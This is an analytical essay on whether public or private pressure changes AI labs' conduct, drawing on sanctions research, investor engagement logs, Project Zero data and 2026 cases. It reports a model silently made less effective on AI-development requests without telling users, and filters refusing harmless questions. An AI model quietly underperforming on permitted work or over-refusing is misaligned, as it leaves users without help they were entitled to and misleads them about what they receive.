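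Labs sometimes fix problems privately without any threat of publicity. OpenAI, for example, had its own reasons to fix the security flaws that government testers reported. A tester who needs the lab's permission to publish has little to threaten it with, although the lab might still fear a leak or a less cautious critic. To credit publicity for a private change, one would need evidence that the lab expected exposure, such as an internal message about how a refusal would look in the press, and not just evidence that somebody could have gone public.

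The threat of publicity may also do harm. In Baron and Diermeier's model, companies that look responsive attract more aggressive campaigns, so a company willing to change may act tough to deter activists. It may also refuse to improve voluntarily if activists can't commit to leaving it alone afterwards, because they might accept the improvement and then demand more. In Baron's model, some companies are too hard to threaten and just maximise their profits. A lab of this kind would ignore both private and public pressure.

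### When critics choose easy targets

The public record can also fill with easy cases because activists, as Baron and Diermeier point out, choose targets they expect to respond. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford for its climate campaign over General Motors, which had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's chairman had supported environmental causes, and the company had a prominent brand that was easier to damage. Such campaigns would succeed more often than campaigns against companies picked at random.

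The direction of the bias depends on who starts the dispute. An employee with a concern can usually press only one employer and may go public because that employer refused, so these disputes may be harder than average. A campaign group can choose among labs and demands, and its donors want to see victories, so it may pick disputes it expects to win. If a list includes both kinds of dispute, the two biases will partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

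Baron offers a reason why easy targets don't all give way before a campaign starts. Activists expect to gain more from a campaign against an easy target, so such a company has to improve more to deter them. Some companies decide this is too expensive and make smaller improvements, which reduce the chance that a campaign would succeed, in the hope that activists will choose another target. In Baron's account, public disputes can therefore involve quite responsive companies, whereas in the sanctions model most of the targets left by the time a dispute becomes public are stubborn.

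### Do real disputes follow the model?

Morgan and Kobayashi tested the sanctions model on threats that governments made between 1945 and 2005. They counted full or partial concessions as successes. The table compares their figures with Drezner's. In both sets, the percentages for threats are shares of all threats.

| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Threats that worked | 90 (46%) | 134 (21%) |
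| Sanctions imposed | 60 | 285 |
| Imposed sanctions that worked | 25 (42%) | 93 (33%) |
| Share of all successes won by the threat alone | 78% | 59% |

In both sets of data, a list of imposed sanctions would miss most of the successes. But in Morgan and Kobayashi's data, imposed sanctions worked more often than threats did, even though threats had already failed in all those cases. If labs resembled these governments, private threats would cause most changes but succeed less often than publicity. The necessity version would then be false, but the rate version could be true. Morgan and Kobayashi's data may also miss some successes, since the data include only threats that appear in the sources, and the researchers think governments probably made others behind the scenes.

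Morgan and Kobayashi then checked whether governments behave for the reasons the model gives. The model predicts, for example, that threats work better when the sender cares more about the issue, because the target should expect it to follow through, but in the data such threats worked less well. The model also predicts that a sender will impose sanctions less often when they would be very costly to the target, since a target that holds out despite such a threat is probably stubborn. In the data, senders imposed them more often. None of the six predictions they tested had consistent support, and they concluded that the bargaining explanation is wrong even though threats often work.

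That conclusion may be too strong, because some of their measures are crude. They assumed that a sender cares most about disputes over military action, territory and weapons supplies, and they classed the same three issues as mattering greatly to the target. A threat over territory may fail because the target cares about the territory, and this could hide any effect of the sender's determination.

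Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the same collection of cases and found more support for bargaining theory. Threats worked better when sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two governments had close diplomatic ties, which the researchers took to mean that the target was less unsure of the sender's resolve. If the same is true of labs, a private threat should work best when it comes from someone the managers already know to be determined. There is therefore some support for the idea that targets respond to expected costs. It is less clear that they bluff and calculate as the model requires, so the 49% and 22% in the example are not estimates for labs.

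Morgan and Kobayashi suggest another explanation, which could matter more for labs than the original model. Businesses adapt to sanctions by finding new suppliers or customers, so most of the economic damage may come at the beginning. Conceding after that would prevent little further damage, so a country might concede to a threat but stand firm once sanctions had begun. A news story could affect a lab in the same way if most of the damage to its reputation occurs on the day the story appears. An employee who went public would then lose their only leverage. This is less likely if the lab expects more stories, loses staff or attracts investigators, because the damage then keeps growing and a concession can still reduce it.

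### Why do the famous public fights succeed?

The AI cases that people usually cite to show the power of publicity are successes. In the worked example, however, publicity fails in 78% of the disputes that become public. Either the example is a poor guide to how labs behave, or the cited cases are not representative of public disputes.

Part of the problem lies with the example. Morgan and Kobayashi write that imposed sanctions cannot work more than half the time in the model. With the payoffs they describe, this isn't always so. The success rate of imposed sanctions is the share of yielding targets among those that hold out, which works out as

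c / (σ + (1 − δ)c)

This stays at or below one half only if c is no greater than σ − δc, meaning that the sender gains at least as much from a successful sanction as it loses from a failed one. Suppose the sender loses much more by going public, with c = 3 instead of 1 and the other numbers unchanged. Then h rises to 0.8. Only 12 of 100 labs give way to the private threat, and 48 of the 88 that hold out are yielding, so publicity works 55% of the time. When critics have a lot to lose, labs take their threats less seriously and bluff more often, so more of the disputes that become public are winnable. This may describe employees who risk their careers better than it describes campaigners, for whom publicity is part of the job.

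The model also assumes that the lab had a chance to give way in private. But a journalist may publish a leaked document about a problem nobody had raised with the managers. The labs willing to yield haven't dropped out by then, so in the example publicity would succeed 60% of the time. A lab may also refuse a private request because it underestimates the reaction, then change its mind when the reaction comes. Something similar happened in the environmental disputes Drezner studied. Many governments gave way within days of the United States imposing sanctions, once they realised it wasn't bluffing.

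But the list is probably also incomplete, because failed public attempts are easily forgotten. If publicity succeeded in 22% of escalated cases, a list of 12 successes would be missing about 42 failures. Someone compiling the list would be unlikely to overlook 42 failed newspaper investigations of AI labs, but could more plausibly overlook 42 failures if they included resignation posts and open letters that hardly anyone read.

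We could learn more by sorting the known cases by whether the lab had first refused a private request. If strategic selection is strong, publicity should succeed less often after a private refusal than in surprise exposures. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 fit this prediction. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill after a leak that came before outside critics could object in private. Tomek Korbak had already warned OpenAI internally when he published his letter, and OpenAI replied only by restating an existing promise on outside evaluators. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and sorting more cases would require knowing what people had asked for in private, which often only they and the lab know.

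## How often does private pressure work where attempts were counted?

Outsiders don't know how many private requests AI labs receive, so they can't calculate how often such requests succeed. In some other fields, the people who make private requests record every attempt, including the failures. Investors log their talks with companies, and security researchers log the software flaws they report.

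### Investors who kept a log

Investors who want a company to pollute less or change its board can write to, call or meet its managers. Investors call this engagement, and most of it stays private. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active ownership*, studied the private records of an asset manager that had approached American companies between 1999 and 2009. The figures here come from Newton's *Active Ownership* (2018), another asset manager's summary of the study. The records covered 2,152 engagements with 613 companies, and 18% succeeded. Success typically took two to three contacts and an average of a year and a half. Requests about corporate governance succeeded in 24% of cases, and requests about environmental or social matters in 13%.

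Dimson and colleagues also found that success was more likely at companies with reputational concerns. Such companies have more to fear from exposure, so some of these private successes may have depended on an unspoken threat of publicity. But these companies may also care more about the issues investors raise.

The same manager, now part of Columbia Threadneedle Investments, recorded 7,415 engagements with 2,465 companies worldwide between 2007 and 2020. About 20% reached a milestone, meaning the company acted to the manager's satisfaction. A milestone could be a new policy, a target or a published report, so it didn't always show that the company behaved differently. After environmental engagements, companies' carbon emissions fell by about 12% relative to their sales, but their total emissions did not change significantly.

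Only 1.5% of the engagements with a single contact succeeded, compared with 44% of those with several. Persistence probably explains only part of the difference, because investors are more likely to keep talking to companies that seem receptive. Many of the single contacts were letters from mass campaigns. Counting every unanswered letter as an attempt would give a far lower success rate than counting only conversations.

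Investors who worked together did much better. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2021) studied coalitions organised by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded with United Nations support. In the April 2026 version, 52.7% of 1,077 engagements succeeded. The average coalition had 26 investors and pressed a company for about two years.

PRI and the investors chose a test of success for each project. Many projects scored a company's policies and disclosures before and after the engagement and counted any increase as a success, which is easier to achieve than getting the company to grant a specific request. Project success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Every engagement in the project on climate lobbying succeeded, which Dimson and colleagues attribute to worldwide support for limiting global warming. If they are right, some of these companies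 might have changed without hearing from the investors. In the project where every engagement failed, the companies lacked the data that investors wanted them to report, so these failures were not necessarily refusals.

TIAA-CREF, an American pension fund, had the highest rate. It negotiated a settlement in 95% of 45 private engagements, according to *Hedge Fund Activism in Europe* (Becht, Franks and Grant, 2010). *Active Ownership* (Viehs, 2013) cites the same research for a figure of 70%, which counts only issues settled before shareholders voted on them.

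| Who made the requests | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One asset manager, 1999–2009 | A milestone that the manager recorded | 18% |
| The same manager, 2007–2020 | A milestone that the manager recorded | 20% |
| PRI coalitions | A test chosen for each project, often a higher score | 52.7% |
| TIAA-CREF | A negotiated settlement | 95% |

The first two rates are similar, but they come from the same manager and overlapping years, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. The other differences could reflect how success was defined, how many investors were involved or how difficult the requests were.

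### Who decides that a request succeeded?

Mirova's *What Makes Shareholder Engagement Successful*, a review of this research, notes that investors often grade the milestones themselves. Dimson and colleagues found that investment managers attracted more money after successful engagements, which gives them a reason to grade generously. Having PRI keep the log for its coalitions is an improvement, but PRI also coordinated the campaigns and helped choose the tests.

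The 2015 study checked whether the manager had waited for a company's share price to rise before claiming a success, which would make the milestones unreliable. Newton reports that many milestones coincided with shareholder meetings and that further analysis made such waiting unlikely. But even if the dates are right, the manager could have taken credit for changes the company had already planned.

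Newton argues that the companies were unlikely to have improved without help, because they were worse governed than companies the manager hadn't approached. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show what a particular company would have done. A better test would apply the same definition of success to similar companies that nobody had contacted. If 15% of those made the same kind of change anyway, a success rate of 18% would mean engagement had achieved very little.

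Investors can also vote against directors and put proposals to other shareholders, which outside critics of a lab cannot do. *Hedge fund activism in Europe* (Becht, Franks and Grant, 2015) raises the possibility that European investors file few proposals because they have real power that they only occasionally need to use openly. A polite letter from an investor may therefore work because the managers know what the investor could do next.

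The size of the investor's own stake seems to matter less. Columbia Threadneedle and its clients held an average of 0.35% of the companies they approached, and larger holdings did not make success more likely once researchers controlled for how hard the manager had pursued each request. But even a small shareholder can file a proposal or recruit larger shareholders. An outside adviser to a lab usually can't do either, while an employee has different leverage, such as threatening to resign.

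The requests also differ from those made to labs. Columbia Threadneedle succeeded somewhat more often when an issue was likely to affect the company's finances. Managers have reason to grant a request that should make the company more profitable, but delaying a new AI model may cost a lab revenue. So none of the percentages in the table is an estimate for labs, and we can't tell whether the rate for labs should be higher or lower.

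### Private requests compared with public ones

Viehs compared private and public pressure on large and medium-sized American companies from 1999 to 2011. The private requests came from the same asset manager that Dimson and colleagues had studied. The public requests were all proposals filed by any shareholder at those companies.

| Subject | Private success rate | Public success rate |
|---|---|---|
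| Corporate governance | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| Social responsibility | 7.5% | 32.2% |
| All requests | 11.5% | 22.3% |

This seems to support the rate version of the claim about labs, that a public attempt succeeds more often than a private one. But Viehs counted a public request as successful if the shareholder filed a proposal and then withdrew it after private talks with managers. He counted a proposal that went to a vote as a failure, even if the company later adopted it. His public success rate therefore measures how often private talks worked after a shareholder had filed a proposal.

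He also counted repeated discussions of one issue as separate private attempts, which lowers the private success rate. The 2015 study used the same manager's records for an overlapping period but grouped repeated contacts together. Its private success rate for governance was 24%, higher than Viehs's public rate of 18%, but its private rate for environmental and social matters was 13%, still much lower than his public rate of 32% for social responsibility. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of companies.

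The gap on social responsibility has several possible explanations. The private requests came from one investor, while the public ones could come from any shareholder, including some with more influence. Public pressure may work better on social matters because companies fear looking callous. Shareholders might also have filed proposals mainly where they expected managers to negotiate. But Viehs describes the public route as a last resort after private talks fail. If so, the public cases would be harder, and his comparison would understate the effect of publicity.

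In 69% of the cases where the manager pressed a company privately, the company also faced a public proposal that year. The proposal could concern a different subject, but a company already dealing with one may have been more willing to settle other complaints quietly.

Viehs used a statistical model to allow for differences in company size, cash, industry and other characteristics. An average company that faced only public proposals in a given year had a 46.7% chance of granting at least one request. If the manager had also approached it privately that year, the chance was 57.8%. Some increase is to be expected, because a company with two requests has two chances to grant one. The model gives a chance of 9.8% for private requests alone, so if the two kinds worked independently, the combined chance would be

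1 − (1 − 0.467)(1 − 0.098) = 0.52

The model's figure of 57.8% is about 6 percentage points higher. Private and public pressure may reinforce each other, or the manager may have approached companies that already seemed likely to give way. The model controls for company characteristics, but not for how much each company's own managers disliked the request.

If the company had also faced public proposals the year before, its chance of granting a request fell from 46.7% to 33.6%. One possible explanation is that easy disputes end early, leaving the hard ones. Viehs suggests another, that companies may still have been working on the previous year's issues.

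A comparison of activist investment funds in Europe points in the opposite direction from Viehs's figures. Becht and colleagues counted 2.6 outcomes per case, such as board changes or the sale of part of a business, for funds that preferred private engagement, but only 0.9 per case in their collection of public campaigns. However, the private figure came from the funds' own files and the public one from newspapers and official filings. If a chief executive resigned during a public campaign, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the fund had wanted this or caused it. Only a small group of funds shared their files, and the researchers knew them through personal contacts.

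In both studies, the private and public cases come from different kinds of records, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to publicity and how much to how cases were counted. A useful comparison would need one log that covers both private and public cases.

### Software flaws with a deadline

Security researchers have a procedure that comes closer to this. Project Zero, a Google team, looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It reports each flaw privately, gives the company 90 days to fix it, and then publishes the details whether or not the company has acted. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero allows another 30 days for users to install the repair (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

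Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 flaws under this deadline. When Schoen (2022) counted, companies had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and refused to fix 14 (3.7%). The other 11 were still open, 8 of them past their deadline. Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* adds that companies missed only one deadline in 2021, although 14% of flaws needed a short extension.

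Project Zero (2019) has updated its count to 29 July 2025. Of 2,131 flaws, it had published 95 before users could get a fix, and it reports that 95.5% were fixed under deadline. This count leaves out reports that companies refused to act on. If companies refused as often as they did in 2019–2021, about 92% of all reports would have led to a fix in time. The 95.5% also includes fixes that took longer than the original 90 days. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, companies fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days.

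The effects of a private request, a threat and publicity are easier to separate in Project Zero's records than in the public record on AI labs. The date of each bug report shows when the private request began, and the company knows from the start when Project Zero will publish the details if it doesn't fix the flaw. If the company fixes the flaw before publication, publicity can't have caused the repair, although the threat of it may have. If it acts only afterwards, publicity is a possible cause.

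The deadline also removes much of the selection bias. Project Zero publishes both fixed and unfixed flaws, so private successes stay in the record. Unlike a government that threatens sanctions, it doesn't decide after each refusal whether following through is worth the trouble, so a company can't hope that the researchers will back down if it holds out.

However, we can't tell from these figures how many flaws companies would have fixed without a deadline. To find out, researchers would have to report similar flaws with no threat of publication and compare the results. Companies do sometimes act without much of a threat, as OpenAI did when government testers reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

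Comparing repair times before and after a policy change would be of limited help. Schoen warns that Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets, and that a change in those choices could affect the figures as much as a change in companies' behaviour. If the team moved from web browsers to computer chips, for example, repairs might take longer even if every company was trying harder.

Project Zero has since added some publicity to the private stage. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July in which the team publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Willis wants to shorten the delay between a supplier repairing a component and the companies that use it passing the repair on to their customers. A quick repair under the trial could be a response to the request,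 the deadline or the early notice.

The high success rate reflects the kind of request as well as the deadline. Software companies usually want their products to be secure, and attackers may use an unrepaired flaw once the details are public. Labs have less reason to grant a request that would delay a launch. People may also disagree about whether a lab has done what it was asked to do, while security researchers can usually test whether a repair works.

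### What a log for AI labs would need

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the early notices. One entry shows a report to Apple about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. According to *Reporting Transparency 2025*, when a case closes, Project Zero moves it to a second table and records whether the company fixed the flaw, refused to, or said the software was working as intended. People who make requests to AI labs could keep a similar log, but they would need stricter rules because success is harder to judge.

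Critics would have to record each request before knowing the outcome. Each entry should give the date, the lab, the exact change requested and what would count as success. Critics could deposit each entry with an independent custodian, who would seal it so that nobody could rewrite it to match what the lab did later. The custodian should also number the entries and publish the total. Otherwise, a critic could seal 50 requests and reveal only the 10 that supported an argument.

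Each request also needs a deadline. Without one, supporters of private pressure could count an unanswered request as pending, while opponents could count it as a failure. Columbia Threadneedle's success rate fell in the later years of its records, partly because some engagements were still open when the records ended. A deadline doesn't have to include a threat to go public, but the entry should say whether the lab received such a threat.

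After the deadline, a third party should compare the sealed request with what the lab did. This judge would need evidence from inside the lab, since a public promise may not lead to change. Ideally, the judge wouldn't know whether the request had been public or private, though this would be impossible in a famous case. To protect employees and advisers, the custodian could publish only the totals. Even with these rules, a granted request could be for something the lab had already planned.

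The private and public attempts must also be comparable, which they won't be if people go public only with their most serious concerns or only after a private refusal. A campaign group with many similar requests could choose at random which to raise privately and which to publish at once. An employee who might lose a job by going public could hardly accept this, so the results might apply mainly to campaigners.

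The number of attempts needed depends on how large a difference the log should be able to detect. Suppose that one route succeeds 20% of the time and the other 50%. A common standard is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the two rates are really equal. Another is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With an equal number of attempts by each route, the number needed per route is

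n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.2 and 0.5, and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. This gives

n = [1.96√0.455 + 0.84√0.41]² / 0.09 = 38.4

The log would therefore need 39 attempts per route, or 78 in total. On average, about 8 of the 39 attempts by the weaker route would succeed, and about 20 of the 39 by the stronger one. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 20% against 30%, would take 294 attempts per route by the same formula.

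The calculation assumes that outcomes are independent, but there are only a few leading labs, and the same executives may decide many requests. If each group of executives received 10 requests, all by the same route, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 75 per route. Using both routes with each group would reduce this problem.

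Public attempts would probably be harder to collect than private ones, since they take more effort and carry more risk. Collecting more private attempts could partly make up for having too few public ones. But even if we knew the private success rate exactly, we would need between 17 and 20 comparable public attempts to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one, depending on whether the public or private rate was higher.

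## What does it prove if a lab acts within days of a story?

Nobody keeps such a log for AI labs, so people who credit publicity with a change usually point out that the lab changed course within days of a critical story. The short delay makes coincidence unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about what the lab would have done without the story.

### How much a short delay is worth

Suppose a lab makes a change within three days of a story. If the story caused the change, let the probability of such a quick response be 0.6, since labs sometimes need longer. The rival is the planned-anyway explanation, that the lab had already decided on the change before the publicity. If the lab was going to announce it on a random day in the next 90, the probability that this day falls within the first three is 3/90, or about 0.033. The likelihood ratio is

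0.6 / (3/90) = 18

A reader who began with even odds should now be about 95% confident that the story caused the change.

This assumes, however, that the story doesn't affect when a lab announces a fix it had already planned. A lab with a fix nearly ready has good reason to announce it early once a story runs, because that may end the bad coverage. If it would announce within three days half the time, the probability of that timing under the planned-anyway explanation rises from 0.033 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises a 50% probability to only about 55%.

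The table shows what happens to a reader who starts out thinking that all three explanations are equally likely.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a change within three days | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story caused the change | 33% | 0.6 | 53% |
| The lab had planned the change and kept to its date | 33% | 0.033 | 3% |
| The lab had planned the change and brought it forward | 33% | 0.5 | 44% |

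The first and third rows, in which the story affected the lab, add up to 97%. The short delay therefore makes coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the story produced the change or only sped it up. Speeding it up can still matter. A fix due on a random day in the next 90 is 45 days away on average, so announcing it at once brings it forward by about six weeks. That would support the speed version of the claim but not the necessity version.

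To tell whether the story caused the change or the lab had already planned it, we need evidence about the lab's plans before the story. Labs sometimes say that a fix was already under way, as OpenAI did in 2024 about its exit agreements. In other cases, an earlier plan is implausible. Suppose a lab reverses something it launched a few days ago, and a reader thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that it had not already planned to. Even if the speed of the reversal is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds that the story caused it rise to 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. Labs made two reversals of this kind in the summer of 2026.

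### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. When users asked about certain risky subjects, such as cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told them so. But when users asked about building advanced language models, Anthropic made Fable less effective without telling them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum essay, points out that Anthropic left this out of its launch announcement and disclosed it only in the system card, a long document on the model's safety.

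Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers began objecting on social media within hours. They included Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". The first version of the article, *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (2026), is timestamped Wednesday afternoon and reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. Late that evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company announced that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

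Critics complained that the limits were secret, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy less than two days after the launch. It is hard to believe that the company had planned before the launch to reverse itself that same week.

Anthropic might still have planned to make the change later. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that visible safeguards take time to get right because people can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly while blocking few harmless requests. Given this reasoning, Anthropic might have meant the hidden limits as a stopgap. But it didn't claim this, although it would have been an easy defence, and the original system card had promised only to detect the targeted requests more precisely. The dates don't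 rule out that publicity merely sped up a planned change, but nothing else suggests it.

Anthropic made another change to Fable about as quickly, but the evidence that publicity caused it is much weaker. Users were also complaining that the model's visible filters were too sensitive. On the Wednesday, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. But Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, had told Goldman on launch day that the company was already working to improve the safeguards after release. The complaints may have affected which mistakes Anthropic fixed first, but the company had announced the work before most of the complaints were made.

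### Meta's withdrawal of an Instagram feature

On Tuesday 7 July, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in a new image. Meta did not notify the person, and anyone who objected had to opt out (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026).

Instagram users were soon posting instructions for opting out (Associated Press, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, 2026). On Wednesday the talent agency CAA publicly called for better protection (TheWrap, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). On Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out. On Friday Meta removed its AI image feature, saying it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following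 privacy backlash*, 2026).

Meta's statement is only modest evidence that public objection was the cause. A company that had already planned the withdrawal would also want to appear responsive, and "feedback" could include private messages. Axios' article is more useful because it came out on the day of the withdrawal, before Meta had changed anything. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI lab, said in the article that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and thinking about what to do next with the product. He might have been concealing a decision, but it sounds as though Meta was still deciding what to do in response to the criticism.

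In both cases a lab abandoned something it had just launched, the change matched the complaint, and nobody has produced a plan for the change that predates the complaint. This is strong evidence that public objection caused both reversals.

### Would a private objection have been enough?

Neither reversal shows that private pressure would have failed. For that, someone would have to have raised the same objection privately and got nowhere.

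Outside researchers learned about Fable's hidden limits when the model came out, so they couldn't object privately beforehand. Anthropic's staff could have, but there is little evidence of whether they did. Behnam Neyshabur, a former employee who criticised the limits publicly, wrote that he had argued for eight months that things were heading this way. He didn't say whether he had argued this to Anthropic's managers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* supposes that employees fiercely debated the policy, but bases this on Anthropic's reputation for open debate.

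The only earlier objection on record came from one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes interviews in which the company showed its models internal documents about the planned limits and asked for their views. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards, raised various concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Anthropic doesn't say whether secrecy was one of the concerns. If it was, the company heard the objection in private, kept the limits secret, and gave way only when people objected in public. Even then, we would learn little about how Anthropic treats warnings from staff, who, unlike a model, can threaten to resign.

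Meta did receive a private objection from CAA, which told Tubefilter (2026) that it had raised concerns with the company on behalf of its clients. But CAA went public the day after the launch, so Meta had hardly any time to refuse the private request first. We cannot use the dates to separate the effects of the private and public objections, and several other groups were pressing Meta at the same time. An opinion piece in The National argues that Meta should have expected the anger, because polls had shown growing unease about AI for more than a year. If so, an employee may well have predicted it too, but the piece gives no evidence that anyone warned the managers.

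Both changes were also easy to make. Anthropic already had a system for switching users visibly to a weaker model, and it estimated that the hidden limits affected only about 0.03% of traffic. The main drawback it mentioned was that it would block more harmless requests for a while. Anthropic met its critics' easier demand, but it did not stop restricting this kind of work altogether, which Willison thought would be much better.

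Meta gave up only one use of its new model. People could still use Muse Image through WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, according to Quartz. Singh writes in *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?* that Meta's decision does not rule out other AI uses of public Instagram posts.

A lab that agrees within days to a demand this easy to meet might also have agreed after a well-placed memo. The cases are consistent with strategic selection, which predicts that publicity succeeds more often when the lab hasn't already refused in private. They provide little evidence of how a lab would respond to a public demand to delay a major model.

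### Which came first?

A journalist usually asks a company for comment before publishing a critical story, so the lab knows the story is coming and may fix the problem first. Suppose a reporter sends questions on Monday, the lab makes the change on Wednesday and the story appears on Friday. Someone who compares the date of the change with the date of publication will conclude that the lab acted on its own initiative.

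In 2025, Reuters investigated chatbots on Meta's platforms that impersonated celebrities without permission. Meta deleted about a dozen of them shortly before Reuters published its findings, according to Samaa TV. Three of the bots had recorded more than 10 million interactions by then, as The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports, so Meta had had plenty of opportunity to notice them. Reuters' questions are a more likely cause of the deletions than a routine clean-up, which would be quite a coincidence just before the story, but we would need to know when Reuters first contacted Meta to be confident.

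If the questions did prompt the deletions, it is debatable whether publicity caused them. A request for comment is a private message with an implied threat of exposure and often a deadline, much like Project Zero's bug reports. If the journalist then dropped the story because the problem was gone, outsiders would never learn that the private message had worked.

To avoid this error, we should measure the delay from when the lab first learned of the story. This makes little difference in the Fable case. Goldman asked Anthropic for comment before publishing, but researchers were already objecting in public.

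A leak can create the opposite problem, because an employee who knows that managers will decide something this week may go to a reporter while there is still time to influence them. Any change will then follow the story closely, even if the story had no effect. Suppose the lab was due to decide within three days and had a 50% chance of choosing the change without a leak. If the leak settled the matter, the change was certain to come within those three days. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so a 50% prior probability that the leak settled the matter rises only to 67%, compared with 95% when the date was random.

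This problem doesn't affect the Fable and Muse Image cases, because the critics were reacting to launches whose timing the labs had chosen. It is more serious for disputes that begin with an insider. A reporter who knows why a source came forward at that moment could help settle it, but publishing the reason might identify the source.

### Matches by chance

The large labs are in the news so often that almost anything they do will follow some critical story. Suppose five such stories about a lab appear each week, at random times. The chance that at least one appears in the three days before any given change is

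1 − e^(−5 × 3/7) = 0.88

A researcher who counted any critical story as a match would link 88% of the lab's changes to publicity, even if the lab had ignored every story. If the story had to be about the same subject as the change, and such stories appeared every 90 days on average, the chance of a match would fall to about 3%.

Even strict matching will produce some false matches if there are enough changes to search. If a lab makes 30 changes a year for its own reasons, and each has a one in 30 chance of following a story on the same subject within three days, we should expect one false match a year. The chance of at least one is 64%. Someone who reports only that match will make it look far more convincing than it is.

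The researcher also has to choose the time limit before looking at the dates. Otherwise they can set it at three days for a change on day 3 and ten days for a change on day 10, and no delay will ever count as evidence against the claim that publicity caused the change.

The Fable reversal passes the stricter test easily, since Anthropic changed exactly what critics had attacked the day before. Dario Amodei's September essay is harder to judge. It came four days after Jacob Coxon's posts, but it would have followed some relevant story if he had published it at any time after the July attack on Hugging Face.

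### Changes that take months

A three-day limit also misses changes that publicity did cause. A lab can switch off a feature in an afternoon but may need months to retrain a model, hire a safety team or negotiate access for outside testers. If a change caused by publicity is equally likely to come on any of the 90 days after a story, a change on day 60 is as likely as it would be if the lab had already planned it for a random day in that period. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the date is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

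Meta deleted the celebrity chatbots before the report appeared, while new safeguards for teenagers were still to come. A researcher who looked only for changes close to the story could credit the deletions to the investigation and miss the safeguards, which might protect more people. Lists of quick responses will therefore tend to suggest that publicity leads only to small concessions.

Allowing more time between a story and a change would include slower changes, but also many more coincidences. If a story on the same subject appeared every 90 days on average, 63% of unrelated changes would follow one within 90 days, compared with 3% within three days. To credit publicity with a slow change, we would need evidence of why the lab began work on it, from its internal documents or from people who were there.

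## Had the lab already planned the fix, and can leaked documents show it?

A lab's claim that it was already working on a fix makes it look responsible and denies critics the credit, but the claim can still be true. OpenAI made this claim in May 2024, after a reporter revealed what the company asked of departing employees. Internal documents leaked within days, so the case is a good test of what such documents can settle.

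### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

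Some people had already resisted in private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April without signing and expected to give up his equity. A second report by Piper's outlet, Vox, said that another employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice, and that OpenAI then told him it could stop him from selling his equity. When one employee asked for more time that spring, an OpenAI representative replied that failing to sign could affect their equity. None of these objections had led to a public change of policy by 17 May.

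Sam Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. He also said the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for about a month. He added that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him and "we'll fix that too". Piper updated her story that evening to include his claim that a change was under way.

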